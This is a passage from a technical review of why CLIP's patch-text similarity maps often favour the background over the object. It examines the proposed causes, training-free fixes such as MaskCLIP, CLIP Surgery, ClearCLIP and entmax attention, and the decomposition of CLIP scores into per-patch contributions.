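To test this, they froze CLIP and trained new projections into a shared space on three million captioned images, using three kinds of pooling. Mean score contrast for ViT-B/16 was −13.86% with attention pooling, −4.11% with plain averaging, and 16.67% with max pooling, which takes the highest value of each coordinate over all patches. Because the patch vectors stayed the same throughout, they must contain enough information to score the object above the background, and the projection determines whether a map shows it. The experiment shows that the choice of pooling can cause the reversal in projections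 added after CLIP was trained, but not that CLIP's own pooling caused it while the encoder was learning.

Their direct evidence for the shift is correlational and weaker than it looks. For each of the 512 coordinates in the shared space, they found the patch whose value was closest to the pooled value, once under max pooling and once under attention pooling. In photographs where the object covered between 25% and 75% of the area, one patch lay on the object and the other on the background for 248.3 coordinates on average. They take this as the reason for the reversal, but two patches picked at random would be split this way for 256 coordinates on average if the object covered half the picture, and for 192 if it covered a quarter. The count is therefore what one would expect if the two positions were unrelated.

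A further problem is that when objects covered less than a quarter of the picture, more coordinates moved from background to object (78.0) than from object to background (45.2). Yet the reversal is strong on COCO, where most objects are small.

### Attention between patches as the cause

In 2023 Li and colleagues instead attributed the bias towards the background to the attention between patches. Queries and keys come from different learned projections, and nothing in training rewards a dog patch for attending to other dog patches. A patch's query may therefore match keys from very different regions, and the final vector then describes those regions instead of the patch's own content.

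To support this, they took the brightest patch on each similarity map and found that usually little of its attention in the last layer fell on the object. This test is close to circular, because the brightest patch on a reversed map tends to be in the background already, and a background patch that attends to more background is attending to patches similar to itself. A fairer test would start from patches known to lie on the object.

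Replacing the attention weights in the last layer of ViT-B/16 with weights computed from the value vectors alone, without retraining, raised mean score contrast on PASCAL Context from −16.73% to 29.13%. The last layer's attention weights can therefore determine whether the contrast is positive or negative. The experiment doesn't establish that links between unlike regions made the contrast negative, since new weights change everything about the block's output, including its length and direction.

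Other results suggest that such links are not the whole cause. Liu and colleagues found that the last attention block's output favours the object even with CLIP's own queries and keys, but that the background is favoured once the model adds this output to the existing patch vector. *ClearCLIP* (2024) likewise attributes most of the noise in CLIP's segmentation maps to that addition. In 2022, Li and colleagues started the image encoder from DINO, a model trained on images alone whose attention follows objects more closely, but the map in their example still favoured the background. They showed this in a picture and reported no measurement.

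### Training as the cause

*CLIP Tricks You* traces the reversal to the training signal, which reaches the patches through the class token's attention. For patch $j$, whose vector is $v_j$, the paper approximates this signal as

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial v_j} \approx \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial s}\,\frac{\partial s}{\partial u}\,\alpha_{0j}$$

where $s$ is the CLIP score, $u$ the image vector and $\alpha_{0j}$ the class token's attention to the patch. A patch with a high weight gets a strong signal, which pulls its vector towards the text. If the object's patches have low weights, they get a weak signal and keep more local detail, at the price of a lower similarity to the text.

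The evidence for this is correlational. In the trained model, patches that the class token attends to strongly also match the text more strongly, but this would be true whether the attention caused the match or the match caused the attention. Nobody in this study trained a model with different attention weights to see whether the reversal changed. The approximation also leaves out the signal that a patch receives through other patches in later layers, and it can't apply directly to the final patch vectors, which get no signal. The SigLIP result narrows the possible explanations a little, since it suggests that the softmax form of the loss isn't needed.

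Shi and colleagues did intervene in training. They propose that vision transformers learn a shortcut they call lazy aggregation. Most patches in a photograph are background, and attention lets every patch receive information from every other, so the model spreads a summary of the object over the many background patches and reads it back from there. They tested the two parts of this idea on models trained to classify ImageNet photographs, measuring how often the patch most similar to the image vector lay inside the object's box:

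- Larger patches, 28 pixels wide instead of 16, reduced the proportion of background patches by about 10%. The measure rose from 44% to 52%, while classification accuracy fell from 62% to 55%.
- Attention limited to small windows in every layer raised the measure from 50.1% to 59.8% in a smaller model. Accuracy fell from 72.3% to 63.9%.

Both changes moved the measure in the predicted direction, but both also made the models worse classifiers, which may explain some of the effect. The models were trained on labels rather than captions, and the measure uses the image vector instead of a text vector. Reversal also can't require attention among all patches in every layer, because it occurs in CLIP's ResNets too, which are convolutional up to their final pooling layer.

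Shi and colleagues then changed the pooling to average, for each coordinate, only the few patches whose values are most stable under a smoothing filter. They report that this removed the preference for background patches in models trained with labels, with images alone and with text. Max pooling in the 2022 experiment also selected patches separately for each coordinate. Pooling therefore has the most support from interventions as the cause, although the original evidence for the shift was poor. This explanation is compatible with the 2023 attention experiment, which changed how a trained model computes its patch vectors but did not test how training had produced them.

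Because of lazy aggregation, a bright background on a direct similarity map is poor evidence that the score depends on the background. Shi and colleagues deleted patches from the input photographs of an ImageNet classifier. Removing the half most similar to the image vector did not reduce accuracy, whereas removing the 70% least similar cut it by up to 60%. The background patches had final vectors that matched the image vector, but the classifier did not need the pixels at those positions. Agarwal and colleagues did find that CLIP relies too much on backgrounds, but they established this by masking groups of patches and recording how the predictions changed.

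### Why does TCLIP find the object?

Khan and Lee never invert their maps, yet they report that the brightest point falls on the object in 77.5% of ImageNet-S photographs. Different measures could explain part of the conflict. If three object patches score 0.9, 0.1 and 0.1 and every background patch scores 0.5, the brightest patch is on the object, but the object's average is 0.37, so the contrast is negative. The choice of measure can't explain the whole conflict, because Liu and colleagues also counted brightest patches and got 19.9% and 14.0%.

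The backbone alone can't be the reason, because Khan and Lee used ViT-B/32, and Li and colleagues found negative contrast for that model on all four datasets. The choice of dataset is also unlikely to be the reason, since those four include COCO and a fifty-category version of ImageNet-S. ImageNet photographs tend to show one large object, which makes the brightest-point test easier. But if the object covers about 28% of the picture, as the overlap scores suggest, a random point would hit it about 28% of the time, far below 77.5%.

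TCLIP's averaging over 25 shifted copies can remove isolated bright spots, and a single spot is enough to fail the brightest-point test. But if all the maps are darker on the object, their average will be too, and smoothing or thresholding doesn't change that. The shifts could still help unintentionally if the software fills the missing strips with low values when it realigns the copies. This would darken the edges of the combined map and make the centre, where photographers usually put the object, relatively brighter.

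The text vector is the most plausible reason. The studies that measured reversal used a vector for a whole text, whereas TCLIP uses the vector of the word itself. Suppose that nearly all whole-text vectors share a direction $c$ of length 1, and write a text or word vector of length 1 as $t = a\,c + r$, where $r$ is the part specific to that text. Its cosine with a patch vector $\hat{p}_i$ of length 1 is then

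$$t \cdot \hat{p}_i = a\,(c \cdot \hat{p}_i) + r \cdot \hat{p}_i$$

If background patches match $c$ better than object patches do, a large positive $a$ can reverse the map. CLIP's loss never compares single word vectors with images, so for these vectors $a$ could be close to zero or negative, which would weaken or remove the reversal. This is a conjecture, and Khan and Lee report no map for the end token that would test it. *ABE-CLIP* (2025) also compares word tokens with patches and keeps the most similar patches for each word, which assumes that high similarity marks the right place. But its output is a score for matching captions to images, which can improve even if some of the chosen patches lie off the object.

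Layer normalisation may be another cause. Liu and colleagues applied CLIP's final normalisation to the patch vectors, but TCLIP's equations omit it, and this omission can change the ranking of the patches.

An experiment with ViT-B/32 on ImageNet-S50 and COCO could separate these explanations. It would compute twelve maps for every object, one for each combination of three text vectors, normalisation on or off, and one image or 25 shifted copies. The text vectors would be the end token of the bare category name, the end token of "a photo of the dog", and the word token "dog" in that same sentence. For each map, the experiment would record the mean score contrast and the position of the brightest point before applying any threshold. A control would score each map against the outline from a different photograph, to reveal any advantage that comes only from a bright centre.

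If the text vector causes the background preference, switching between the end token and the word token should change the sign, even with a single unshifted image. If the shifted copies cause it, the brightest point should move onto the object only when the software combines them, and the control should show how much of that movement is a centre effect. If all twelve maps favour the background, TCLIP's result must depend on a step that Khan and Lee did not describe.

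## Which changes to the forward pass correct the map?

Researchers can correct the reversal without retraining CLIP by changing how its last layers use their existing weights. Most of these changes are to the last attention block, where each patch takes in values from all the others just before CLIP compares the patches with the text.

### MaskCLIP keeps each patch's own value

The simplest change is to stop that exchange between patches. In *Extract Free Dense Labels from CLIP*, Zhou, Loy and Dai (2021) first tried to fine-tune CLIP's image encoder for segmentation, but the fine-tuned model failed on categories missing from the training data. They then left the weights alone and changed only the last layer, and they called this method MaskCLIP. An unrelated pre-training method is also called MaskCLIP, and *Sparse Attention for Dense Open-Vocabulary Prediction in CLIP* (Zohra, Zhao and colleagues,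 2026) cites the pre-training paper when it describes the segmentation method.

Zhou and colleagues reasoned from CLIP's ResNets, where a single attention operation forms the image vector at the very end. Its query comes from the average over all grid positions, and each position supplies a key and a value. If $a_i$ is the weight on position $i$ and $F$ is the linear map that follows, then, leaving out the division into heads,

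$$u = F\Big(\sum_i a_i v_i\Big) = \sum_i a_i F(v_i)$$

The image vector is therefore a weighted average of the vectors $F(v_i)$, which already lie in the shared space. Zhou and colleagues supposed that each $F(v_i)$ describes what is at position $i$ and can be matched with a text vector. MaskCLIP drops the queries and keys, computes $F(v_i)$ for every position and compares each one with the text vector.

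In a vision transformer, the same change amounts to giving each patch an attention weight of 1 on itself and 0 on every other position:

$$\hat{x}_i^{L} = x_i^{L-1} + \sum_h W_{VO}^{L,h}\,\mathrm{LN}(x_i^{L-1})$$

The result then goes through the remaining steps to the shared space. There is good reason to trust the patches' values more than their queries. Training shaped the values because they reach the class token, but it never shaped the patches' queries because only the class token's query affects the loss in the last layer.

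Zohra and colleagues found that keeping only the values raised the mean intersection over union on PASCAL VOC from 13.35% to 35.53% for ViT-B/16, and from 6.48% to 14.84% for ViT-L/14. To compute this segmentation score, the software gives each patch the category that matches it best, then averages the overlap with the true outlines over all categories.

Reading the last layer's values directly improves segmentation much more than it improves a map of one word. Liu and colleagues found that it raised ViT-B/16's average segmentation score from 11.9% to 26.3%. But the brightest patch for a named object fell inside the object's box in only 21.8% of cases, against 19.9% for the final patch vectors, and the average response was no higher inside the box than outside. Segmentation is easier because it only compares categories within a patch. This explains at most part of the difference, because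 the values also did slightly worse than the final patch vectors at naming the category of a boxed region (8.4% against 11.3%).

Since MaskCLIP treats each patch in isolation, its maps tend to be noisy. Zhou and colleagues smoothed them by letting patches with similar keys share their predictions. (Their printed formula sums the patch's own prediction instead of its neighbours', which would only rescale each patch, so it is presumably a misprint.) They also removed any category whose confidence stayed below 0.5 everywhere in the image, which filters out some of the categories that aren't present.

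### CLIP Surgery: similar patches share their values

CLIP Surgery, the method that Li and colleagues proposed in 2023, lets patches exchange information but changes which ones do. It replaces the match between a query and a key with the match between two values:

$$\alpha_{ij} = \frac{\exp(v_i \cdot v_j/\sqrt{d_k})}{\sum_m \exp(v_i \cdot v_m/\sqrt{d_k})}$$

Each patch then receives $\sum_j \alpha_{ij} v_j$ as before. The idea is that a dog patch draws mostly on other dog patches because their value vectors are similar. Li and colleagues' claim that a patch always matches itself best holds for cosines but not for dot products, which also grow with vector length. For example, a value vector of (1, 0) has a dot product of 1 with itself and 3 with (3, 1), so a patch with a long value vector can still dominate its neighbours.

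Changing several layers this way causes a problem. Each altered layer passes on vectors unlike those in training, and the next layer's weights do not suit them. CLIP Surgery avoids this with a second path. The original path runs unchanged from start to finish. After layer $d$, a copy of the patch vectors branches off and collects the outputs of the altered attention blocks, which still take their input from the original path. If $\mathrm{VV}^{\ell}(\cdot)_i$ is the output at patch $i$ of layer $\ell$'s attention block with value–value weights, the new final patch vector is

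$$z_i^{L} = x_i^{d} + \sum_{\ell=d+1}^{L} \mathrm{VV}^{\ell}\big(x^{\ell-1}\big)_i$$

Li and colleagues set $d$ to 7, so the second path covers roughly the last half of a 12-layer encoder. The exact value made little difference on COCO with ViT-B/16, where mean score contrast varied by only 0.42 points across values of $d$ from 1 to 10.

The second path also leaves out the feed-forward blocks. Li and colleagues projected the class-token output of each block into the shared space and compared it with the texts of the correct labels. The output of the last feed-forward block had a cosine of 0.1231, well below the average that CLIP's image vector has with wrong labels. This is weak evidence for leaving the blocks out of a map, because they measured the class token and the map uses patches. CLIP also uses each block's output only in a sum with the others.

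Their ablation on PASCAL Context with ViT-B/16 gives better evidence. It measures mean score contrast, which is negative when the map is brighter on the background than on the object.

| Version of the network | Mean score contrast |
|---|---|
| Unchanged | −16.73% |
| Value–value attention in the last layer only | 29.13% |
| Value–value attention in many layers, one path | −7.73% |
| Many layers, second path with attention and feed-forward blocks | 32.30% |
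| Many layers, second path with feed-forward blocks only | −4.28% |
| Many layers, second path with attention blocks only | 34.32% |

Changing the last layer accounts for about 90% of the total improvement. Changing many layers requires the second path, which gains only about 5 points over changing the last layer alone. Leaving out the feed-forward blocks accounts for 2 of those points.

The last row matches the result for the complete method, so the altered rows probably also include the method's remaining part, the subtraction of shared features. If so, 29.13% may slightly overstate the effect of value–value attention by itself in the last layer.

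With the complete method, contrast was positive for all five CLIP models on all four datasets, ranging from 28.11% to 44.60%. The method also does better than inverting the original map. For ViT-B/16 on ImageNet-S50, the overlap with the true outline was 62.41%, compared with 48.00% for the inverted map.

### Subtracting what all the labels share

The subtraction is meant to remove the stray bright spots that appear in the map regardless of the text. For each patch, the method estimates how well the patch matches labels in general and subtracts this from every label's score.

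Let $\hat{p}_i$ be the vector of patch $i$ from the second path, after projection and scaling to length 1. Let $\hat{t}_c$ be the text vector of label $c$ and $\hat{u}$ the image vector, also scaled to length 1. Each of the $K$ labels gets a weight according to how well it fits the whole image:

$$g_c = \frac{e^{2\,\hat{u}\cdot\hat{t}_c}}{\sum_{b=1}^{K} e^{2\,\hat{u}\cdot\hat{t}_b}}$$

Li and colleagues then multiply the patch and text vectors coordinate by coordinate, subtract the weighted average over the labels, and add up the coordinates. Since the last step is a plain sum, the result is the same as subtracting an average of cosines:

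$$R_{ci} = \hat{p}_i\cdot\hat{t}_c - \sum_{b=1}^{K} g_b\,(\hat{p}_i\cdot\hat{t}_b)$$

Suppose the two labels are "dog" and "grass", and their cosines with the image vector are 0.26 and 0.22. Their weights are then 0.52 and 0.48. The table shows the calculation for three patches.

| Patch | "dog" before | "grass" before | Weighted average | "dog" after | "grass" after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog's face | 0.26 | 0.18 | 0.222 | 0.038 | −0.042 |
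| Lawn | 0.17 | 0.25 | 0.208 | −0.038 | 0.042 |
| Stray spot | 0.27 | 0.27 | 0.270 | 0.000 | 0.000 |

Before the subtraction, the stray spot is the brightest patch for both labels. Afterwards, the dog's face is brightest for "dog" and the lawn is brightest for "grass".

Li and colleagues introduced the weights to emphasize labels that clearly fit the image, but they have very little effect. CLIP's cosines for different labels are close together, so even a gap of 0.055 makes one weight only 12% larger than the other. This also explains why replacing the factor 2 with other values between 1 and 10 changed the contrast on COCO by only 0.12 points.

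If there is only one label, its weight is 1, so the formula subtracts the label's score from itself and the map is zero everywhere. The method therefore needs other labels or a substitute for them. For a single phrase or a whole caption, Li and colleagues subtract the patch's cosine with an empty text. This assumes that an empty text contains the part that real texts share. The assumption is supported by the similar stray spots in the maps for empty and real texts.

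The subtraction makes each map depend on the list of labels. The map for "dog" shows where the image fits "dog" better than the other labels on the list. If "cat" replaced "grass", this map would change, although the CLIP score for "dog" would stay the same. When "dog" and "grass" are the only labels, both maps are multiples of the difference between the two cosines, with opposite signs. After min-max scaling, each value in one map is therefore 1 minus the corresponding value in the other.

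The subtraction lowers every label's score at a patch by the same amount, so the highest-scoring label stays the same and segmentation does not improve. The subtraction does help when comparing scores from different images. Li and colleagues applied it to the class token's vector to decide which labels are present in an image, and mean average precision on PASCAL Context rose from 47.09% to 52.61%.

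### Later changes to the last layer

Several later methods differ from CLIP Surgery in how they decide which patches are similar. SCLIP, as Zohra and colleagues describe it, adds the match between two queries to the match between two keys. GEM, from *Grounding Everything* (2023), computes attention separately with queries, keys and values, then averages the results. It scales the vectors to length 1 before comparing them, so that long vectors don't dominate, and uses one extra round of attention beforehand to bring similar vectors closer together. Like CLIP Surgery, GEM runs as a second path beside the original encoder and shares its weights. *VideoGEM* (2025) extends GEM to finding actions in videos.

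NACLIP compares keys and favours patches that are close together in the image, with a preference that falls off with distance as a bell curve. This suits most objects, which occupy connected areas, but the preference is built into the method rather than learned by CLIP.

Other methods take the similarities from another model. *Direct Segmentation without Logits Optimization for Training-Free Open-Vocabulary Semantic Segmentation* (2026) gives the example of ProxyCLIP, which replaces CLIP's attention weights with similarities from DINO. These methods are also training-free, but the accuracy of their outlines then comes partly from the information about object boundaries in DINO's features.

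ClearCLIP compares queries with each other and omits the last layer's residual addition and feed-forward block. When Liu and colleagues tested ViT-B/16, the brightest patch fell inside the object's box in 48.9% of cases without the residual addition and 19.2% with it. Replacing the feed-forward block's output at every patch with the average over all patches made almost no difference, so that block was not the main cause of the poor localization.

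Zohra and colleagues removed the same parts while keeping CLIP's own query–key attention, and measured segmentation on PASCAL VOC:

| Last layer | ViT-B/16 | ViT-L/14 |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 13.35% | 6.48% |
| Without the feed-forward block | 13.79% | 7.44% |
| Without the residual addition | 30.41% | 8.33% |
| Without either | 31.30% | 33.98% |

Their conclusion that the residual addition degrades the maps holds for ViT-B/16, but in ViT-L/14 neither removal helps much without the other. The maps therefore improve a great deal even with CLIP's original attention weights, as long as nothing else is mixed in.

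Zohra and colleagues' own proposal is to replace the softmax with entmax, a function that sets low weights to exactly zero. A softmax gives every patch a positive weight, so each patch takes in a little from everything in the picture. In its sparsest form, entmax subtracts a threshold from every score and sets negative results to zero. The threshold is chosen so that the weights sum to one. For scores of 1.0, 0.8, 0.1 and −0.5, the threshold is 0.4 and the weights are 0.6, 0.4, 0 and 0. A softmax would give 0.41, 0.33, 0.17 and 0.09. The experiments use a milder version, closer to the softmax.

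The effect depends on how widely the attention was spread before the change. The table shows segmentation scores on PASCAL VOC when only the last layer's attention is altered and the residual addition and feed-forward block are kept.

| What the patches compare | ViT-B/16, softmax | ViT-B/16, entmax | ViT-L/14, softmax | ViT-L/14, entmax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Query with key (original) | 13.35% | 23.25% | 6.48% | 12.64% |
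| Queries | 33.21% | 42.58% | 6.11% | 17.52% |
| Keys | 21.33% | 30.08% | 5.02% | 9.69% |
| Values | 45.27% | 42.52% | 24.55% | 30.92% |

Comparing values works best with a softmax in both models, which supports Li and colleagues' choice. In ViT-B/16 it is also the only case where entmax does harm. According to Zohra and colleagues, the attention in that case already falls mostly on patches of the same object, so entmax removes useful weights. Two controls with the original query–key attention, run at a lower resolution, suggest that it matters which weights are removed. The softmax scored 13.44% at that resolution and entmax 21.75%. Deleting the same number of weights at random gave 13.38%. Only sharpening the softmax gave 19.41%, so most of the gain comes from concentrating the attention and a smaller part from the exact zeros.

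Liu and colleagues compare the main methods on five segmentation datasets without a background category. The averages are:

| Method | Change | ViT-B/16 | ViT-L/14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | None | 12.6% | 5.4% |
| MaskCLIP | Each patch keeps its own value | 28.0% | 13.7% |
| SCLIP | Compares queries and keys with themselves | 37.1% | 23.6% |
| ClearCLIP | Compares queries; no residual addition or feed-forward block | 37.5% | 34.5% |
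| NACLIP | Compares keys; favours neighbours | 38.2% | not reported |
| TraceCLIP | Also uses patch contributions | 39.8% | 39.0% |

SCLIP and ClearCLIP score almost the same on the smaller model but differ by 10.9 points on the larger one. This fits the finding that ViT-L/14 improves sharply once both the residual addition and the feed-forward block are removed.

Small differences between papers mean little, because Liu and colleagues copied most of these scores from earlier work, and procedures vary. MaskCLIP with ViT-B/16 scores 12.6% on the street scenes of Cityscapes in their comparison, but 22.7% in the one by Li and colleagues, who cut each photograph into eight pieces. Cutting prevents patches in different pieces from exchanging information, which *Looking Beyond the Window* (2026) tries to remedy by extending attention across the pieces. CLIP Surgery is absent from Liu and colleagues'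 comparison, but its central idea, value–value attention, remains in use. *Refining Open-Vocabulary Semantic Segmentation via Regional Semantics and Visual Prototypes* (2026) applies it in CLIP's last layer.

### Outlier patches and how to move them

All these methods leave the earlier layers unchanged. In those layers of many vision transformers, a few patches acquire far longer vectors than the rest. These outliers tend to lie in uniform areas such as sky or a plain wall. *Vision Transformers Need Registers* (2023) removed them by retraining models with registers, so that the long vectors appeared in the registers instead of the patches.

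An outlier is a problem for a relevance map because its vector no longer describes its own patch. In *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers*, Jiang, Dravid and colleagues (2025) trained simple classifiers on single vectors from DINOv2, a successor of DINO. The classifiers identified the photograph's ImageNet category 84.5% of the time from an outlier's vector, compared with 73.3% from the vector of a central patch. A bright outlier on a map for "dog" may therefore only reflect that the picture contains a dog somewhere.

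Jiang and colleagues traced the outliers in OpenCLIP's ViT-B/16 to the feed-forward block of layer 6, where fewer than ten neurons were consistently very active at outlier patches. A neuron here is one coordinate of the vector between the block's two linear maps. To find such neurons automatically, they averaged each neuron's activity over the outlier patches of many images and kept the ten neurons with the highest averages.

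Their remedy needs no training and adds one extra position to the input, initially all zeros. During the forward pass, they copy each of these neurons' highest activity to the extra position and set the neuron to zero everywhere else. The long vector then forms at the extra position, outside the image. The model needs the long vector somewhere. When they silenced the neurons without moving the activity, accuracy on ImageNet fell by about 20%, but with the extra position it stayed at 71.3%.

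Moving the outliers mainly improves maps of the class token's attention, so it does not replace changing the last layer. On 4,276 ImageNet photographs with outlined objects, the overlap of these maps with the object rose from 34.7% to 40.0% for OpenCLIP, though the share of correctly classified pixels fell from 76.0% to 74.2%. The patch vectors hardly became more useful. The segmentation score with a trained classifier on top rose from 40.2% to 40.3%, and the score of a method that discovers objects from the similarity of patches rose from 30.8% to 30.9% on PASCAL VOC 2007. In the experiment by Shi and colleagues, trained registers did not remove OpenCLIP's preference for the background either.

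The number of outliers in a model depends on the definition. Jiang and colleagues count vectors above a fixed length, which they set at 75 for OpenCLIP. *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?* (2026) counts the longest 2% of vectors as outliers, so it finds some in every model, even one whose vectors all have nearly the same length.

### Does a map from an altered network explain CLIP?

Zhao and colleagues object that changing the architecture makes an explanation less interpretable, even if the encoder's weights stay frozen. Li and colleagues stress that CLIP Surgery copies every parameter from CLIP and adds no extra model, layer or fine-tuning. In their view, methods that add any of these no longer explain the original CLIP.

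The objection matters little for localisation. If the aim is to find the dog, any calculation that finds it will do, and we can judge the map by comparing it with the dog's true outline. Maps from the altered networks match such outlines far better than maps from the original patch vectors.

Leaving CLIP's weights unchanged does not guarantee a faithful map, because a network's output also depends on how its weights are connected. In the CLIP Surgery ablation, value–value attention in many layers gives a contrast of −7.73% on one path and 32.30% on two, with identical weights. The first map favours the background and the second favours the object, so they cannot both be true accounts of CLIP.

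Suppose two copies of CLIP differ only in the queries and keys of the last layer. Given the same photograph, the class token attends almost entirely to the dog in one copy and almost entirely to the lawn in the other. The two copies can then give the photograph very different CLIP scores for "dog". But MaskCLIP doesn't use those queries and keys, so it produces the same map for both copies. CLIP Surgery with an empty text does too, because its second path computes the last layer's attention from the values alone. For at least one copy, the map must therefore be wrong about which patches the score depends on.

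MaskCLIP's map reflects how CLIP computes the score more closely than a direct similarity map does, because it shows the values that the class token combines in the last layer. In a ResNet, MaskCLIP omits only the weights $a_i$, which determine how much each position contributes to the score.

Whether an altered map happens to be faithful is a matter for experiments on the unaltered CLIP. Zhao and colleagues removed pixels from photographs in the order of their brightness on a map, and in a separate run added pixels in the same order. They recorded CLIP's accuracy after each step and subtracted the average for removal from the average for addition, so a higher result means a more faithful map. On ImageNet, CLIP Surgery scored 0.070 and MaskCLIP 0.049. On COCO, where CLIP had to find the right image for a caption, the order changed: MaskCLIP scored 0.010 and CLIP Surgery −0.037. (A negative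 score need not be worse than chance, because the test stops at half the pixels, so the images in the removal run always keep more of the picture.)

In the same study, CLIP Surgery's brightest point fell on the object in 57.6% of ImageNet-S photographs, compared with 40.4% for MaskCLIP. CLIP Surgery therefore located objects better, even though its maps were less faithful for captions. Zhao and colleagues attribute its weakness in the removal test to its nearly uniform brightness across the object, which helps outline the object but doesn't show which pixels matter most to the score.

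## How can the CLIP score be divided among the patches?

Every map so far uses the patches in a way that CLIP does not when it computes its score. Gandelsman and colleagues leave the network unchanged and split the image vector into the parts that came from each patch. This split is possible because the encoder builds the class token's final vector by addition. The text vector's dot product with the whole image vector then equals the sum of its dot products with the parts.

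### From the class token to shares of the score

Writing out the residual additions of all the layers for the class token gives

$$x_0^{L} = x_0^{0} + \sum_{\ell=1}^{L}\sum_{h}\sum_{i=0}^{N} \alpha_{0i}^{\ell,h}\, W_{VO}^{\ell,h}\, \mathrm{LN}(x_i^{\ell-1}) + \sum_{\ell=1}^{L} \mathrm{MLP}^{\ell}\big(\mathrm{LN}(\hat{x}_0^{\ell})\big)$$

The first term is the class token's starting vector, which is the same for every image. The middle sum has one term for each layer, head and position, and the last sum holds the feed-forward outputs. The softmax that produces the attention weights is not linear, but the weights are fixed numbers once the forward pass has computed them for an image.

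Leaving out the final layer normalisation for now, the contribution of patch $i$ is the sum of its attention terms after projection into the shared space:

$$c_i = \sum_{\ell=1}^{L}\sum_{h} P_I\, \alpha_{0i}^{\ell,h}\, W_{VO}^{\ell,h}\, \mathrm{LN}(x_i^{\ell-1})$$

For ViT-B/16, with 12 layers, 12 heads and 196 patches, this sorts 28,224 small vectors into 196 larger ones. The dot product of the image vector with the text vector is then

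$$u \cdot w = \sum_{i=1}^{N} c_i \cdot w + c_0 \cdot w + r \cdot w$$

Here $c_0$ is the class token's contribution to itself through attention, and $r$ is the projected sum of the starting vector and the feed-forward outputs. *Enhancing Concept Localization in CLIP-based Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) uses the same split and treats $r$ as a small remainder.

The map consists of the $N$ values $c_i \cdot w$. Dividing them all by $\|u\|\,\|w\|$ turns them into shares of the CLIP score without changing the pattern. (For the last layer, these values also equal a gradient multiplied by what attention adds, which links them to some gradient maps.)

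The final layer normalisation complicates the sum. It changes a vector $x$ into

$$\mathrm{LN}(x) = \gamma \odot \frac{x-\mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2+\epsilon}} + \beta$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and spread of the vector's coordinates, $\gamma$ and $\beta$ are the learned scale and shift, $\odot$ multiplies coordinate by coordinate, and $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Normalising each term separately would give the wrong total, because $\sigma$ depends on the complete vector. Gandelsman and colleagues therefore take $\mu$ and $\sigma$ from the forward pass and treat them as constants. The multiplication by $\gamma/\sqrt{\sigma^2+\epsilon}$ then becomes part of the projection. They split what remains, $\beta - \gamma\mu/\sqrt{\sigma^2+\epsilon}$, equally among the attention terms.

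For a given text, this split adds the same amount to every patch. The brightest patch stays the brightest, but a negative value can become positive, so the sign of a single value means less than the differences between patches.

### The three-patch example with attention

In the earlier example, the word "dog" was (0.6, 0.8) and the patches were A = (3, 4), B = (4, 3) and C = (−4, 3). Now suppose the encoder has one layer with one head, its value and output maps leave vectors unchanged, and the class token gives A, B and C attention weights of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.7. The image vector is then the weighted sum of the patches, (−1.7, 3.1).

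| Patch | Attention weight | Cosine with "dog" | Contribution to "dog" | Cosine with "grass" | Contribution to "grass" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| B | 0.2 | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| C | 0.7 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.60 | 2.10 |
| Sum | 1.0 | | 1.46 | | 3.10 |

The contributions to "dog" add up to 1.46, which is the dot product of the image vector and the word's vector. Patch B now ranks above A, because it matches the word almost as well and gets twice the attention. The map for "grass" changes more. The direct similarity map was brightest at A, but C now contributes 2.10 of the total 3.10. Dividing both sums by the image vector's length, 3.54, gives CLIP scores of 0.41 for "dog" and 0.88 for "grass".

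### What the contributions leave out

Patch C contributes nothing to the dot product with "dog", but it lowers the score by making the image vector longer. Without C's part, the image vector would be (1.1, 1.0). Its dot product with "dog" would still be 1.46, but its length would fall from 3.54 to 1.49, and the cosine would rise from 0.41 to 0.98. The contributions correctly divide the dot product, but they don't predict how the score would change if a patch were removed. Deleting pixels from a real image would also change the attention weights and every later vector.

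Gandelsman and colleagues call their terms direct effects. A direct effect is what a block adds to the class token that reaches the output through the residual connections alone. The decomposition leaves out the block's indirect effects, which arise because its output is also part of the input to later blocks and can change their attention weights, values and feed-forward outputs.

Suppose a lawn patch takes in information about the dog next to it in layer 3, and the class token reads it from that patch in layer 12. The map then credits the lawn, although the information came from the dog's pixels. According to *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025), attention splits into local contributions only if the content at each position is itself local. In *Decomposing and Interpreting Image Representations via Text in ViTs Beyond CLIP*, Balasubramanian, Basu and Feizi (2024) note that a contribution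 belongs to a position in the input of a particular block, not to one in the original image. The lazy aggregation that Shi and colleagues describe, in which background patches take up a summary of the object, is this kind of mixing.

The feed-forward blocks cause a smaller gap in the division of the score. They transform what the class token has already collected from the patches, and their output is counted in $r$ rather than assigned to any patch.

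### How much do the omitted terms matter?

Gandelsman and colleagues measured this on three OpenCLIP models by mean ablation. They replaced a term in the sum with its average over the ImageNet validation images, then checked how often the model still chose the right category. The table shows the accuracy after they replaced all the feed-forward terms, and then after they also replaced the class token's attention to itself.

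| Model | Unchanged | Feed-forward terms averaged | Class token's own term averaged too |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 70.22% | 67.04% | 67.32% |
| ViT-L/14 | 75.25% | 74.12% | 73.87% |
| ViT-H/14 | 77.95% | 76.30% | 76.29% |

They also averaged the attention layers, starting from the first. Accuracy hardly changed until they reached the last four layers, so these layers account for most of the direct effect.

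These results justify a map built from late attention terms, but they don't show that the other blocks are unimportant. The feed-forward blocks still ran as usual and shaped the input to every later layer. Averaging also removes only the differences between images, so a term could add a large constant to every CLIP score and still appear unimportant in this test.

Not all vision transformers show this concentration in the last layers. Balasubramanian and colleagues replaced the outputs of whole layers with their averages, starting from the last layer. The accuracy of CLIP and DINOv2 soon fell to zero, but models trained on ImageNet reached zero only after more than half their layers had been replaced.

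The terms can also be summed by head instead of by patch. To label the heads in the last four layers of ViT-L/14, Gandelsman and colleagues started with 3,498 image descriptions written by ChatGPT. For each head, their algorithm picks the description whose direction captures the most variation in the head's output between images, removes that direction, and repeats. When they replaced each head's output with its projection onto 60 such directions, and every other term with its average, accuracy was still 72.77%.

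Some heads received descriptions with a common theme, such as colours, shapes or places. Splitting one head's output by patch shows which patches its information came from. For a head with place descriptions, the patches showing the Eiffel Tower scored high for the text "Photo taken in Paris, France".

They used Waterbirds to test whether these labels correspond to something the model uses. They averaged the contributions of the heads labelled with places and, as a control, those of ten random heads. The table gives accuracy on the worst-performing combination of bird and background.

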